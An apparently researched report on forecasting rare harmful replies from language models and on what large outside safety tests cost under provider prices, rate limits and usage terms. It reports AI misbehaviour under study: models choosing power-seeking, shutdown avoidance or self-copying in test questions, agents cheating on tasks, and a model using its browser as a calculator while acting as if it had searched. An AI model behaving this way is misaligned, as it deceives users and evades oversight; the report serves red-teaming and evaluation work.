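| 9 | 0.06% | −2.004 | −4.712 |
| 10 | 0.05% | −2.028 | −4.606 |

An ordinary least-squares fit of the last column on the scores gives a = −4.54 and b = −13.81. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so Q is −(11.51 − 13.81)/(−4.54), or −0.51. Converting back, the forecast for the worst prompt is an elicitation probability of about 19%. It is 6% for 10,000 prompts and 37% for a million. (With the sign of b as printed in the paper, the same line would put the worst of 1,000 prompts at 99%, when the table has it at 1%.)

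The line also gives the behaviour frequency. A failure probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, where log S is about −15.5, so roughly one prompt in five million should fail more than half the time.

The aggregate risk is much higher than the worst-query risk here. The ten probabilities add up to 2.5%, so 100,000 prompts with the same mix would produce about 2.5 failures on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues also allow for prompts worse than any in the test by drawing the top thousandth from the fitted line, which raises that chance to about 99%.

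### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 prompts designed to draw out one piece of harmful information. They then made forecasts from small sets, mostly of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and compared them with the actual results on 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

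For misuse, 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. For worst-query risk across the various set sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

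The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the test grew from 100 prompts to 1,000.

The method had its clearest advantage in forecasting behaviour frequency. Its average error was a factor of six or seven, while the baseline was off by a factor of 2,000 or more, because a moderate error in the height of the tail causes a very large error in the number of prompts that cross a threshold. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets cut the method's error to a factor of about 2.4, so much of the original error came from which prompts happened to be in the test.

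Jones and colleagues also tried the method on choices a model might make without a malicious user. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On single questions, the worst-query forecasts were typically within about 15% of the true probability. Where no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. The researchers acknowledge that such questions are a weak guide to what an agent would do with real tools.

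A tester with a tight budget could also use forecasts to decide how to spend it. One experiment compared using many prompts from a cheap model with using fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option would find the worse prompt 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often correct. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

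### What it costs an outsider

For most of these results, Jones and colleagues wrote one harmful sentence for each topic and calculated the probability that the model would reply with exactly that sentence. This probability is the product of the sentence's token probabilities, which can all be computed in a single pass through the model, so a test of 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 passes. But a fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for harm, since a model could give the same information in many other words.

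Without log-probabilities, a tester has to estimate each prompt's elicitation probability by sampling the prompt repeatedly. Taking 1,000 samples for each of 1,000 prompts requires a million samples, which is still too few to measure probabilities much below 1 in 1,000. A prompt that fails on average once in 10,000 samples has a 90% chance of showing no failures in 1,000, and a measured probability of zero has no score to plot. Of the ten prompts in the worked example, about three would show no failures. Some of the other 990 would fail once or twice by chance and replace them in the top ten.

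Jones and colleagues suggest saving samples by dropping prompts that look unlikely to have the highest failure rates. This works well when the top prompts fail often. In the example, though, a first round of 100 samples per prompt would produce a failure from only about two of the top ten.

The researchers did test repeated sampling on a smaller scale, collecting 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no test prompt failed more than half the time but a later one did, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases. This is the most relevant result for outside testers, but it took at least a million replies and concerned failures common enough to show up in a few hundred samples of one prompt.

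Forecasting by repetition makes sense for finding out whether some prompt will work reliably, but new prompts are still a better use of the money for measuring the overall failure rate. In the worked example, a million new prompts would produce at least 25 failures, enough to measure the rate without extrapolation.

### Which closed models return log-probabilities

Access to log-probabilities has worsened for Google's models. Google introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A user later reported that they had stopped working on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models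 (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

Whether OpenAI's models provide log-probabilities depends on whether they reason before replying. According to a comment in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview. Some later models let customers turn reasoning off, and customers have obtained log-probabilities that way. The forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that this worked with both models, except when replies had to follow a fixed data format. Another user, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but had trouble with GPT-5.4-mini.

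According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't. If log-probabilities are still unavailable when a model uses reasoning, the latter two don't return them. For any other model, including Anthropic's, a tester can check with one trial request.

Even when a provider offers log-probabilities, they may not be enough for the shortcut. These interfaces return probabilities for the tokens the model writes and a few alternatives, while Jones and colleagues needed them for a sentence they chose themselves. An outsider can measure how likely a reply is to open with a particular word only if that word is among the tokens returned. If the tester turns reasoning off, the test may also not cover the version most users get. With reasoning on, the probability of a harmful answer depends on the reasoning before it, so the tester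 would have to sample the reasoning many times anyway.

### Better probabilities and prompts outside the test

A researcher who has the model's weights can avoid the fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues used their altered, less safe models to estimate the probability of any harmful reply, and then tested how well such estimates predict the risk from new prompts. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model reword each one 25 times, and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

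1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of the test prompts are above τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will be. The predictions matched the other 70% of the rewordings well.

This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula uses only the observed distribution and fits no line to the tail, so for any τ above the highest probability in the test, F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero. Most requests would also have had rewordings in both groups, so the "unseen" prompts were mostly new wordings of familiar requests. The experiment supports using better probabilities, but it doesn't show that the line holds further into the tail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also proposes feeding more precise estimates into these forecasts.

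### Where forecasts go wrong

Ten points are very few for a long extrapolation. If the top prompt in the worked example had an elicitation probability of 3% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 19% to 43%. The highest of 1,000 scores can easily vary that much by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this noise tends to make forecasts too high when the tail is straight, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

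Other errors depend on the model. The forecast will be too low if the top scores rise faster than the line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they level off. The worst case is a rare kind of prompt that the test misses, such as one using a trick that nearly always works, because the line through the other prompts gives no sign of it.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were also too low on real prompts. They took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older versions of ChatGPT, and calculated the probability that a model's reply to each message would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. That is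 a much shorter extrapolation than the hundredfold ones in the original study.

They remedy this by training the model until its tail fits the line. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared forecast error to about a third while barely changing the model. An outsider testing a closed model can't do this, though a developer could.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a longer forecast would have taken millions or billions of prompts. They expect the method to work at those scales, since a billion is only a little further along a logarithmic axis. The results on toxic messages are a reason to doubt this, because any bend in the tail causes larger errors the further the forecast extends.

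A forecast also assumes that future users will send the same mix of prompts as the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, examined how much this matters for more common failures by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a new model before its release. For GPT-5.4, using conversations from an earlier model's users changed the estimated rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Larger errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the real service. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

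An outsider can copy this approach with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models, and their estimated failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The method doesn't need log-probabilities, and it uses prompts that real people wrote. But it counts only the failures that appear in the replay and doesn't extrapolate to rarer ones, so a replay of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

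Attackers who adapt are harder to forecast than ordinary users. Jones and colleagues' prompts all came from a fixed set of instructions, and none responded to the model's earlier replies. Someone who rewrites each prompt in response to the last refusal draws prompts from a different distribution, which shifts as the attack goes on. A tester could count each whole attack as one trial, as Kaur does, and forecast from the attacks that came closest to working, but would need to run the same attack hundreds or thousands of times to estimate how close it came.

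## What the test costs and how long it takes under published limits

A forecast based on repeated sampling can take a million samples, and ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million. The cost depends on the price per sample, which depends mainly on how much the model writes.

Providers charge one price for input tokens, which the customer sends, and a higher price for output tokens, which the model writes. The calculations below use a reference sample with a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, or roughly 375 and 750 English words. On 21 November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. One sample therefore costs

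(500 × $8 + 1,000 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.044

or 4.4 cents, of which 4 cents pays for the reply.

A tester who can wait for the replies can usually halve the price by using a batch service, which accepts thousands of requests together and processes them later. On 4 October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed a 50% batch discount on input and output for all the models it included. That list predates Fable 5.2, but the figures below assume that the same discount applies, which lowers the price of the sample to 2.2 cents.

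| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples | Batch price | Standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $66 | $132 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $660 | $1,320 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $6,600 | $13,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | $66,000 | $132,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | $660,000 | $1.3 million |

A student could afford the test in the first row, but only a well-funded organisation could afford the one in the last. If the tester plans to tolerate one failure, the test needs 58% more samples, which raises the batch price to $104 for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and to about $104,000 for 1 in a million.

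### Reasoning, grading and repetition

Customers also pay for any reasoning a model writes before its reply, even if they never see it. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, for example, applies the output price to both the reply and the reasoning. Suppose Fable 5.2 writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before each 1,000-token reply, and Anthropic charges for them the same way. A batch sample then costs 20.2 cents instead of 2.2, and the one-in-a-million test costs about $605,000.

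Choosing a lower reasoning setting saves money, but if the test finds no failures, that result applies only to that setting. Reasoning length also varies from prompt to prompt, so a tester should run a few hundred samples first and base the budget on their average cost. The cost of a typical sample is a poorer guide because a few very long replies can make up much of the bill.

Grading costs less than generating the samples. Suppose a model grader reads 2,000 tokens per sample, including its instructions, and writes a 50-token verdict. At October's batch price for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, this costs about 0.11 cents per sample, or $3,400 for three million samples. Using Fable 5.2 as the grader would cost 0.9 cents per sample, adding 41% to the price of the samples.

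The cheaper grader can cost less overall even if it misses more failures. If Haiku caught 80% of real failures, the tester would need 25% more samples to reach the same bound than with a grader that caught them all, and the one-in-a-million test would cost about $87,000 with grading. If Fable caught 95%, the test would cost about $98,000. This comparison depends on having measured both graders' sensitivities, and it excludes human review. Checking 3,000 flagged replies would take 250 hours and add $12,500 at $50 an hour.

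Each new version of a model needs a new test, and versions follow each other quickly. Fable 5.1 was the newest Fable model on Anthropic's price list in early October 2026, and Fable 5.2 had replaced it by late November. Running the one-in-a-million test on four versions a year would cost about $264,000, not counting grading.

Approved researchers may also pay more per token than ordinary customers. On 21 November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6 Cyber, available through the company's trusted-access programme, at $20 and $100 per million tokens, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra and two and a half times that of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A reference sample on GPT-6 Cyber costs 11 cents. Google charged the same for the cybersecurity and ordinary versions of Gemini 4 Neon, but excluded the "Cyber Permissive" versions of its Gemini 4 models from promotional discounts.

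### How providers limit speed and spending

Providers also restrict how quickly customers can draw samples and how much they can spend. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and a monthly spending cap. These limits apply to a whole organisation, so a tester shares them with any colleagues on the same account.

The limits depend on the organisation's usage tier, which the provider assigns. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* names three standard tiers, Start, Build and Scale, with higher limits on the higher tiers. The table gives the limits for Fable 5.2 on 1 December 2026. All Claude models share the batch queue, which holds requests waiting for a model.

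| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Requests in the batch queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | 500,000 |

A new organisation may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits than these. Customers on the Custom tier have no monthly cap and arrange their limits with Anthropic.

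The tightest per-minute limit sets how fast a test can run. On the Start tier, the request limit would allow 4,000 reference samples a minute and the input limit 1,000, but the output limit allows only 100. At that speed, the tester uses 2.5% of the permitted requests.

Anthropic enforces these limits with a token bucket. The customer's allowance refills continuously up to a maximum, and each request uses some of it. On the Start tier, the output allowance for Fable 5.2 refills at about 1,700 tokens a second. Anthropic may also enforce a limit over intervals shorter than a minute, for example by treating 60 requests a minute as one a second. Spacing 100 requests evenly over a minute, one every 0.6 seconds, should therefore avoid the errors that sending them all at the start of the minute may cause.

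A ramp limit restricts how quickly a customer's use can grow. Anthropic takes the highest number of tokens per minute that the customer has recently used on the model, adds a fixed step, and rejects requests above the total. A tester who starts at full speed can therefore get errors while below the ordinary limits. To avoid this, the tester can start slowly and add at most one step per minute.

Batch requests avoid the ramp limit and have their own queue, so they suit large tests of single replies. Testers also have to separate errors from replies, because a program that records rejected requests as harmless samples will inflate the number of harmless replies.

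### The spending cap runs out first

If each sample costs c and the tester has a budget of B, the budget buys B/c samples. If they are all clean, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about

3c / B

The next table applies this to Anthropic's monthly caps, at 2.2 cents per sample. The last column shows how long a tester would take to reach each cap when paying the standard price and sampling as fast as the output limit allows.

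| Tier | Batch samples per month | Lowest failure rate they can rule out | Time to spend the cap at the standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22,700 | 1.3 in 10,000 | 1.9 hours |
| Build | 45,500 | 6.6 in 100,000 | 1.3 hours |
| Scale | 9.1 million | 3.3 in 10 million | 3.9 days |

On the Start tier, 100 samples a minute at 4.4 cents each cost $4.40 a minute, so $500 lasts 114 minutes. The tester then has to wait until the next month, even though the rate limit would have allowed more than four million samples in 30 days. At the standard price, $500 buys about 11,400 samples, half as many as at the batch price, so the test can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 3,800.

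The caps also make some tests impractically slow. At the batch price, the one-in-a-million test would take 11 years on the Start tier and five and a half years on the Build tier. No model version is likely to remain available that long. By December 2026, Anthropic had already deprecated Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. On the Scale tier, the same test fits within one month's cap, and the one-in-10-million test takes four calendar months.

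Since the cap resets at midnight UTC on the first of each month, a tester can start a test near the end of one month and finish it early in the next. A Start customer could spend $1,000 in two days this way, enough for the $660 test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A much larger test requires a higher tier.

According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, the company assigns tiers automatically, and no deposit or purchase moves a customer up. Customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. A tester with a $66,000 grant and a new account therefore depends on Anthropic to approve higher limits, and should ask well before the test begins.

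Speed becomes the main constraint only for customers with a very high cap or no cap. At the Scale tier's output limit, generating 30 million reference samples would take 26 days, running continuously. The batch queue holds 500,000 samples at a time, so it would have to be filled about 60 times, which would take two months if it cleared once a day.

### Agent runs

An agent test costs far more per sample than a test of single replies, because each sample is a whole run. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 writes 100,000 tokens per run while it plans, calls tools and corrects its work. The output alone costs $4 at the standard price. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost at least $120,000, compared with $1,320 for single replies.

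The Start tier's limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute allows an average of one run per minute, so 30,000 runs would take about 21 days. But the tier's $500 monthly cap pays for only 125 runs, so the full test would take 20 years. Those 125 runs take about two hours and, if all are clean, rule out a failure rate of 2.4% or higher. The Scale tier's output limit would allow the full test to finish in under three days.

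The input can cost more than the output because the model processes the entire run so far at each step. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens from the model and 1,000 from its tools. By the end, the run contains 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed 9.9 million tokens of input. At $8 per million tokens, that input would cost $79, compared with $4 for the output.

Prompt caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores the earlier part of the run and charges less when the model processes it again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read from the cache on Fable 5.2, and storing new material generally costs 1.25 times the input price. With caching, the input in the example costs about $3.90, which brings the total to $7.90 per run. The 30,000 runs then cost about $238,000 instead of $2.5 million.

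Caching also makes the test faster, because Anthropic doesn't count cache reads towards the input limit. At the Scale tier's limit of 4 million input tokens a minute, the test would take 52 days without caching, instead of under three. But the cheapest kind of cache lasts only five minutes, so if a run waits longer than that for a tool, the tester may have to pay to store its material again.

The batch discount is much harder to use for agents. A tester who runs the agent's tools could send each step as a batch request, but a 100-step run would have to go through the queue 100 times. Anthropic's service for hosting agents has no batch discount and adds $0.08 per hour of running time.

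Some agent runs are shorter. Anthropic's price list includes an example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The session costs 70.5 cents, or 52.5 cents if most of the input comes from the cache. At those prices, 30,000 sessions would cost between $15,750 and $21,150. Agent runs therefore vary so much in cost that estimating the cost of a test requires their average length as well as their number.

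### OpenAI's prices and limits

GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2, so the costs of single replies on Fable 5.2 also apply to it. OpenAI's price list gives $8 and $40 per million tokens, and a second rate of $4 and $20 that is almost certainly the batch price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same 50% batch discount for the earlier model. A tester who can wait a few hours, but not as long as a batch might take, can send background requests, which cost 30% less than standard with a two-hour window and 40% less with an eight-hour one.

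OpenAI's tiers are called Build, Launch and Grow. OpenAI's *Compare models* listed the token limits for GPT-6.2 Astra on 4 December 2026. The other limits in the table are for GPT-6 Astra on 24 October. The two models have identical token limits, so their other limits may well be the same.

| Tier | Tokens per minute | Requests per minute | Input tokens in the batch queue | Reference samples the queue holds |
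|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 1 million | 5,000 | 3 million | 6,000 |
| Launch | 4 million | 10,000 | 200 million | 400,000 |
| Grow | 40 million | 15,000 | 15 billion | 30 million |

If each reference sample counts as 1,500 tokens, the Build tier allows about 670 samples a minute, or three million in just over three days. The batch queue is much more restrictive on that tier, since it would have to fill and empty 500 times to run the same test. On the Grow tier, the queue could hold the one-in-10-million test all at once. At the standard price, a Grow customer could finish the one-in-a-million test in 200 minutes, not counting the time needed to reach full speed.

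OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tester needs about an hour and a half to increase traffic tenfold. Failed requests count towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending them slows the test.

The tester's maximum reply length also affects the speed. OpenAI counts a request as the larger of its estimated length and this maximum. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens, a Build customer can send only 100 requests a minute, even if most replies are much shorter. Lowering the maximum allows more requests but cuts off long replies, possibly before the harmful part. Anthropic counts only the output tokens the model writes, so its customers don't face this trade-off.

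OpenAI automatically moves an organisation up a tier when its total credit purchases reach a threshold. It also approves a monthly usage limit for each organisation. A tester should check that limit before starting, since even the Grow tier's speed is of little use if the test costs more than the limit.

### Google's prices and limits

Gemini 4 models cost less per token than Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Google Cloud's price list of 30 November 2026 also includes a half-price rate for them, and Google advertises a 50% discount on batch requests generally. The table compares the cost of a clean result at one in a million for several models at half price. The Claude Opus and Sonnet prices date from 4 October, and the Carbon and Argon prices took effect on 1 December.

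| Model | Standard price per million input and output tokens | Half-price reference sample | Clean result at 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | 2.2 cents | $66,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon | $4 and $20 | 1.1 cents | $33,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 and $15 | 0.83 cents | $24,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | 0.55 cents | $16,500 |
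| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 and $7.50 | 0.41 cents | $12,400 |

These costs hold only if every model writes replies of the same length. A cheaper model may save no money if it reasons for twice as long. A tester also cannot save money by testing Hydrogen in place of Carbon, because a bound on one model's failure rate does not apply to the other.

Google sells its models through Google Cloud and the Gemini API. As of 12 August 2026, Google's *Billing* listed monthly spending caps for the Gemini API of $250 on Tier 1, $2,000 on Tier 2, and between $20,000 and $100,000 on Tier 3. If these caps and the half-price rate apply to Gemini 4 Neon on the Gemini API, a month of samples with no failures can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 10,000 on Tier 1 and 1 in 80,000 on Tier 2. On Tier 3, the limit is between 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 4 million, depending on the cap.

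A new customer has to wait for the larger budgets. Google's Tier 2 requires $100 in total payments and three days since the first payment, and Tier 3 requires $1,000 and 30 days. Customers can ask for higher limits, but Google doesn't guarantee them.

Google may also limit how much a customer can spend in ten minutes. On 2 October 2026, these limits were $10 on Tier 1, $50 on Tier 2 and $200 on Tier 3. A Tier 1 customer who spent $10 every ten minutes would still reach the $250 monthly cap in a little over four hours.

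Customers who prepay can buy at most $5,000 of credit at a time, and they lose all access when the balance reaches zero. A long test therefore needs automatic top-ups. Otherwise it may stop overnight, and the model version may have changed by the time the tester resumes.

According to Google Cloud, an organisation's throughput on the platform depends on its spending over the previous 30 days. This favours testers at institutions that already use Google Cloud heavily for other work.

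### Published tests at current prices

Sample counts from published tests give a rough idea of what similar work would cost on the most expensive models. The estimates below use 2.2 cents per reply and $4 per agent run, which leaves out the cost of input. They are not the researchers' actual bills, since several of the studies ran small models on the researchers' own computers.

| Test | Size | Estimated cost |
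|---|---|---|
| One pass through AdvBench | 520 replies | $11 |
| OpenAI's replay of WildChat conversations, for one model | 100,000 replies | $2,200 |
| Repeated sampling by Jones and colleagues, at 100 replies per prompt | 1 million replies | $22,000 |
| Repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues, for one model | 3.13 million replies | $69,000 |
| Davidov and colleagues' prediction of the first unsafe reply | 30 million replies | $660,000 |
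| Gray Swan's cheating test, for one model | 125 agent runs | $500 |
| AISI's check of GPT-5.4 for cheating | 475 agent runs | $1,900 |

The agent tests are affordable because they look for fairly common failures. Gray Swan's 125 runs would use exactly one month's allowance under Anthropic's lowest cap. Confirming a small difference between two good models costs much more. For example, it would take about 13,000 runs of each model to confirm GPT-6.2 Astra's narrow lead over GPT-6.2 Sol. At 100,000 output tokens per run, that would cost $52,000 for Astra and $13,000 for Sol.

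In the smaller tests, staff time could easily cost more than the samples, because someone has to write the prompts, build the agent scenarios and check the grader. The samples needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 cost $66, far less than a week of work, so cheaper tokens would hardly change the total. In the one-in-a-million test, the samples are likely to be the largest expense.

### Cheaper tokens and longer runs

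Token prices for the strongest models have been falling. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost 20% less than their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The drop is larger over several generations, from 8.25 cents for a reference sample on Claude Opus 4.1, priced at $15 and $75, to 2.2 cents on Opus 5.5.

Prices can also rise. Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon doubled in price on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended, and Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. A tester who budgeted for Carbon or Argon at November prices and started in December could have afforded only half the planned samples.

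Limits have also moved in both directions. On Anthropic's Start tier, Opus 5.5 allows 4,000 requests a minute, compared with 1,000 for Opus 5. But both allow 400,000 output tokens a minute, so reference samples are no faster to collect on the newer model. In July 2026, Google let Tier 2 customers of the Gemini API spend $200 every ten minutes, but by October it had cut that limit to $50.

The upper bound on the failure rate falls only in proportion to the price. With $1,000 a month, a tester could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 12,000 on Fable 5.1 and can rule out 1 in 15,000 on Fable 5.2. Even if prices halved every year, it would take more than three years for the same budget to rule out a rate ten times lower.

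Longer agent runs can cancel these savings. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, copies that each handle part of the task. If a thousand subagents wrote 100,000 tokens each, the output would cost $4,000 per run. The Scale tier's monthly cap would cover 50 such runs, and 50 runs without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

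A tester can sometimes avoid paying for whole runs by saving a run just before a critical decision, such as whether to delete a file, and sampling only what follows. If the saved part has 200,000 tokens and the model writes 5,000 more, each sample costs about 24 cents with caching, compared with about $8 for the full 100-step run. But the tester still needs many different saved runs, for the same reason that repeating one prompt isn't enough. The bound also applies only to the decisions the tester chose to sample and excludes any failure that begins earlier in a run.

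## Account enforcement, terms of service and safeguards that stop a test

A tester with enough money and high enough rate limits for a large test may still not be allowed to run it. To search for rare harmful replies, a program usually sends thousands of similar, sensitive requests from one account, which looks much like misuse to the provider.

Suppose a tester sends one request 10,000 times to measure how often a model explains how to make chlorine gas. Someone who wants the instructions might do the same, hoping for one useful reply. Sending 10,000 different requests makes a better test but looks no more innocent. It also resembles distillation, the use of a large model's outputs to train a smaller or competing model (WinBuzzer, 2026), because a company doing this also sends many prompts and saves the replies. The tester differs from the attacker and the company mainly in what they do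 with the replies, which the provider can't see.

### What the terms allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, including API customers. It forbids intentionally bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and one of its examples is "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)". A plain harmful request from a public test set seems to fit that description. The policy also forbids creating several accounts to avoid detection or to send "identical or similar inputs" that break its other rules, so splitting the test between accounts doesn't help.

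Anthropic also requires permission to train an AI model on Claude's replies. This rule targets copying, but it could affect a tester who trains a grader on those replies. It could also affect anyone who uses Davidov and colleagues' method on Claude, which trains a prediction program on the model's replies.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", as long as nobody uses the results to train a substitute for OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't define the boundary between evaluation and safety testing. A test of arithmetic is clearly permitted and 30,000 unapproved requests for nerve agents are clearly prohibited, but a test of how often an agent cheats on ordinary office tasks could count as either evaluation or safety testing. OpenAI may grant exceptions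 to specific partners case by case, sometimes with written terms.

Google's rules are less clear. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares five providers' terms as of November 2025. It describes Google's rules as "broad, vague, and light touch" and finds them spread across the Gemini API terms, the general terms for Google's APIs and a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. All five providers banned platform abuse, which often included breaching guardrails and getting around bans. The researchers concluded that work on how easily users can breach guardrails would be prohibited, whether or not it counted as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws).

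Automated querying is normal on an API but often prohibited in a chat app. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) ban access "through automated or non-human means" unless the user has an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. A large scripted test therefore has to use the API, where the model may have different instructions and settings, so the results may not apply to people who use the app. API use is also restricted. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbade API customers to circumvent rate limits or bypass safety mitigations.

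### From a warning to a ban

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. The warning option was added recently, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. A blocked request is much less serious, and Anthropic states that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API, allow the company to suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rules. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. It accepts no liability for data lost through a suspension, so it is safer for testers to save replies as they arrive. Because the contract is with the whole organisation, one person's test could also cut off colleagues who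 use the model for other work.

Testers can also lose prepaid money. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) make credits non-refundable except where the law requires a refund, and allow OpenAI to cancel a customer's balance when it terminates their access. A tester who had prepaid $66,000 to test for a one-in-a-million failure could lose any unspent credit. Buying credit in smaller amounts limits that loss.

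Account bans are common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in nine succeeded if the appeals and decisions concern the same accounts. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason or separate API customers from chat app users, so nobody outside the company can tell how many bans affected researchers.

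A suspension also limits what the tester can conclude. Suppose a tester plans 30,000 samples, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the provider closes the account after 12,000 samples with no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/12,000, or 1 in 4,000. This bound holds even if a harmful reply triggered the suspension and the tester never received it, because the calculation uses only the harmless samples before the first failure, as in a test designed to stop at the first failure.

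But in that case, the claim that the model never failed would be false. If the provider later reopens the account and the tester resumes counting from 12,000, the record will omit the hidden failure and the final bound will be too low. A tester who can't find out why the provider closed the account should count the suspension as one failure before continuing.

Legal action is less likely, but it could be much more expensive. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (March 2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point to two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works. Companies have used the first law against security researchers. In the paper's closest example from generative AI, OpenAI responded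 to a lawsuit by the *New York Times* by arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Under Anthropic's contract, if a third party sues Anthropic over a customer's use that broke the policy, the customer has to defend Anthropic and cover the damages. The contract's usual limit on liability doesn't apply.

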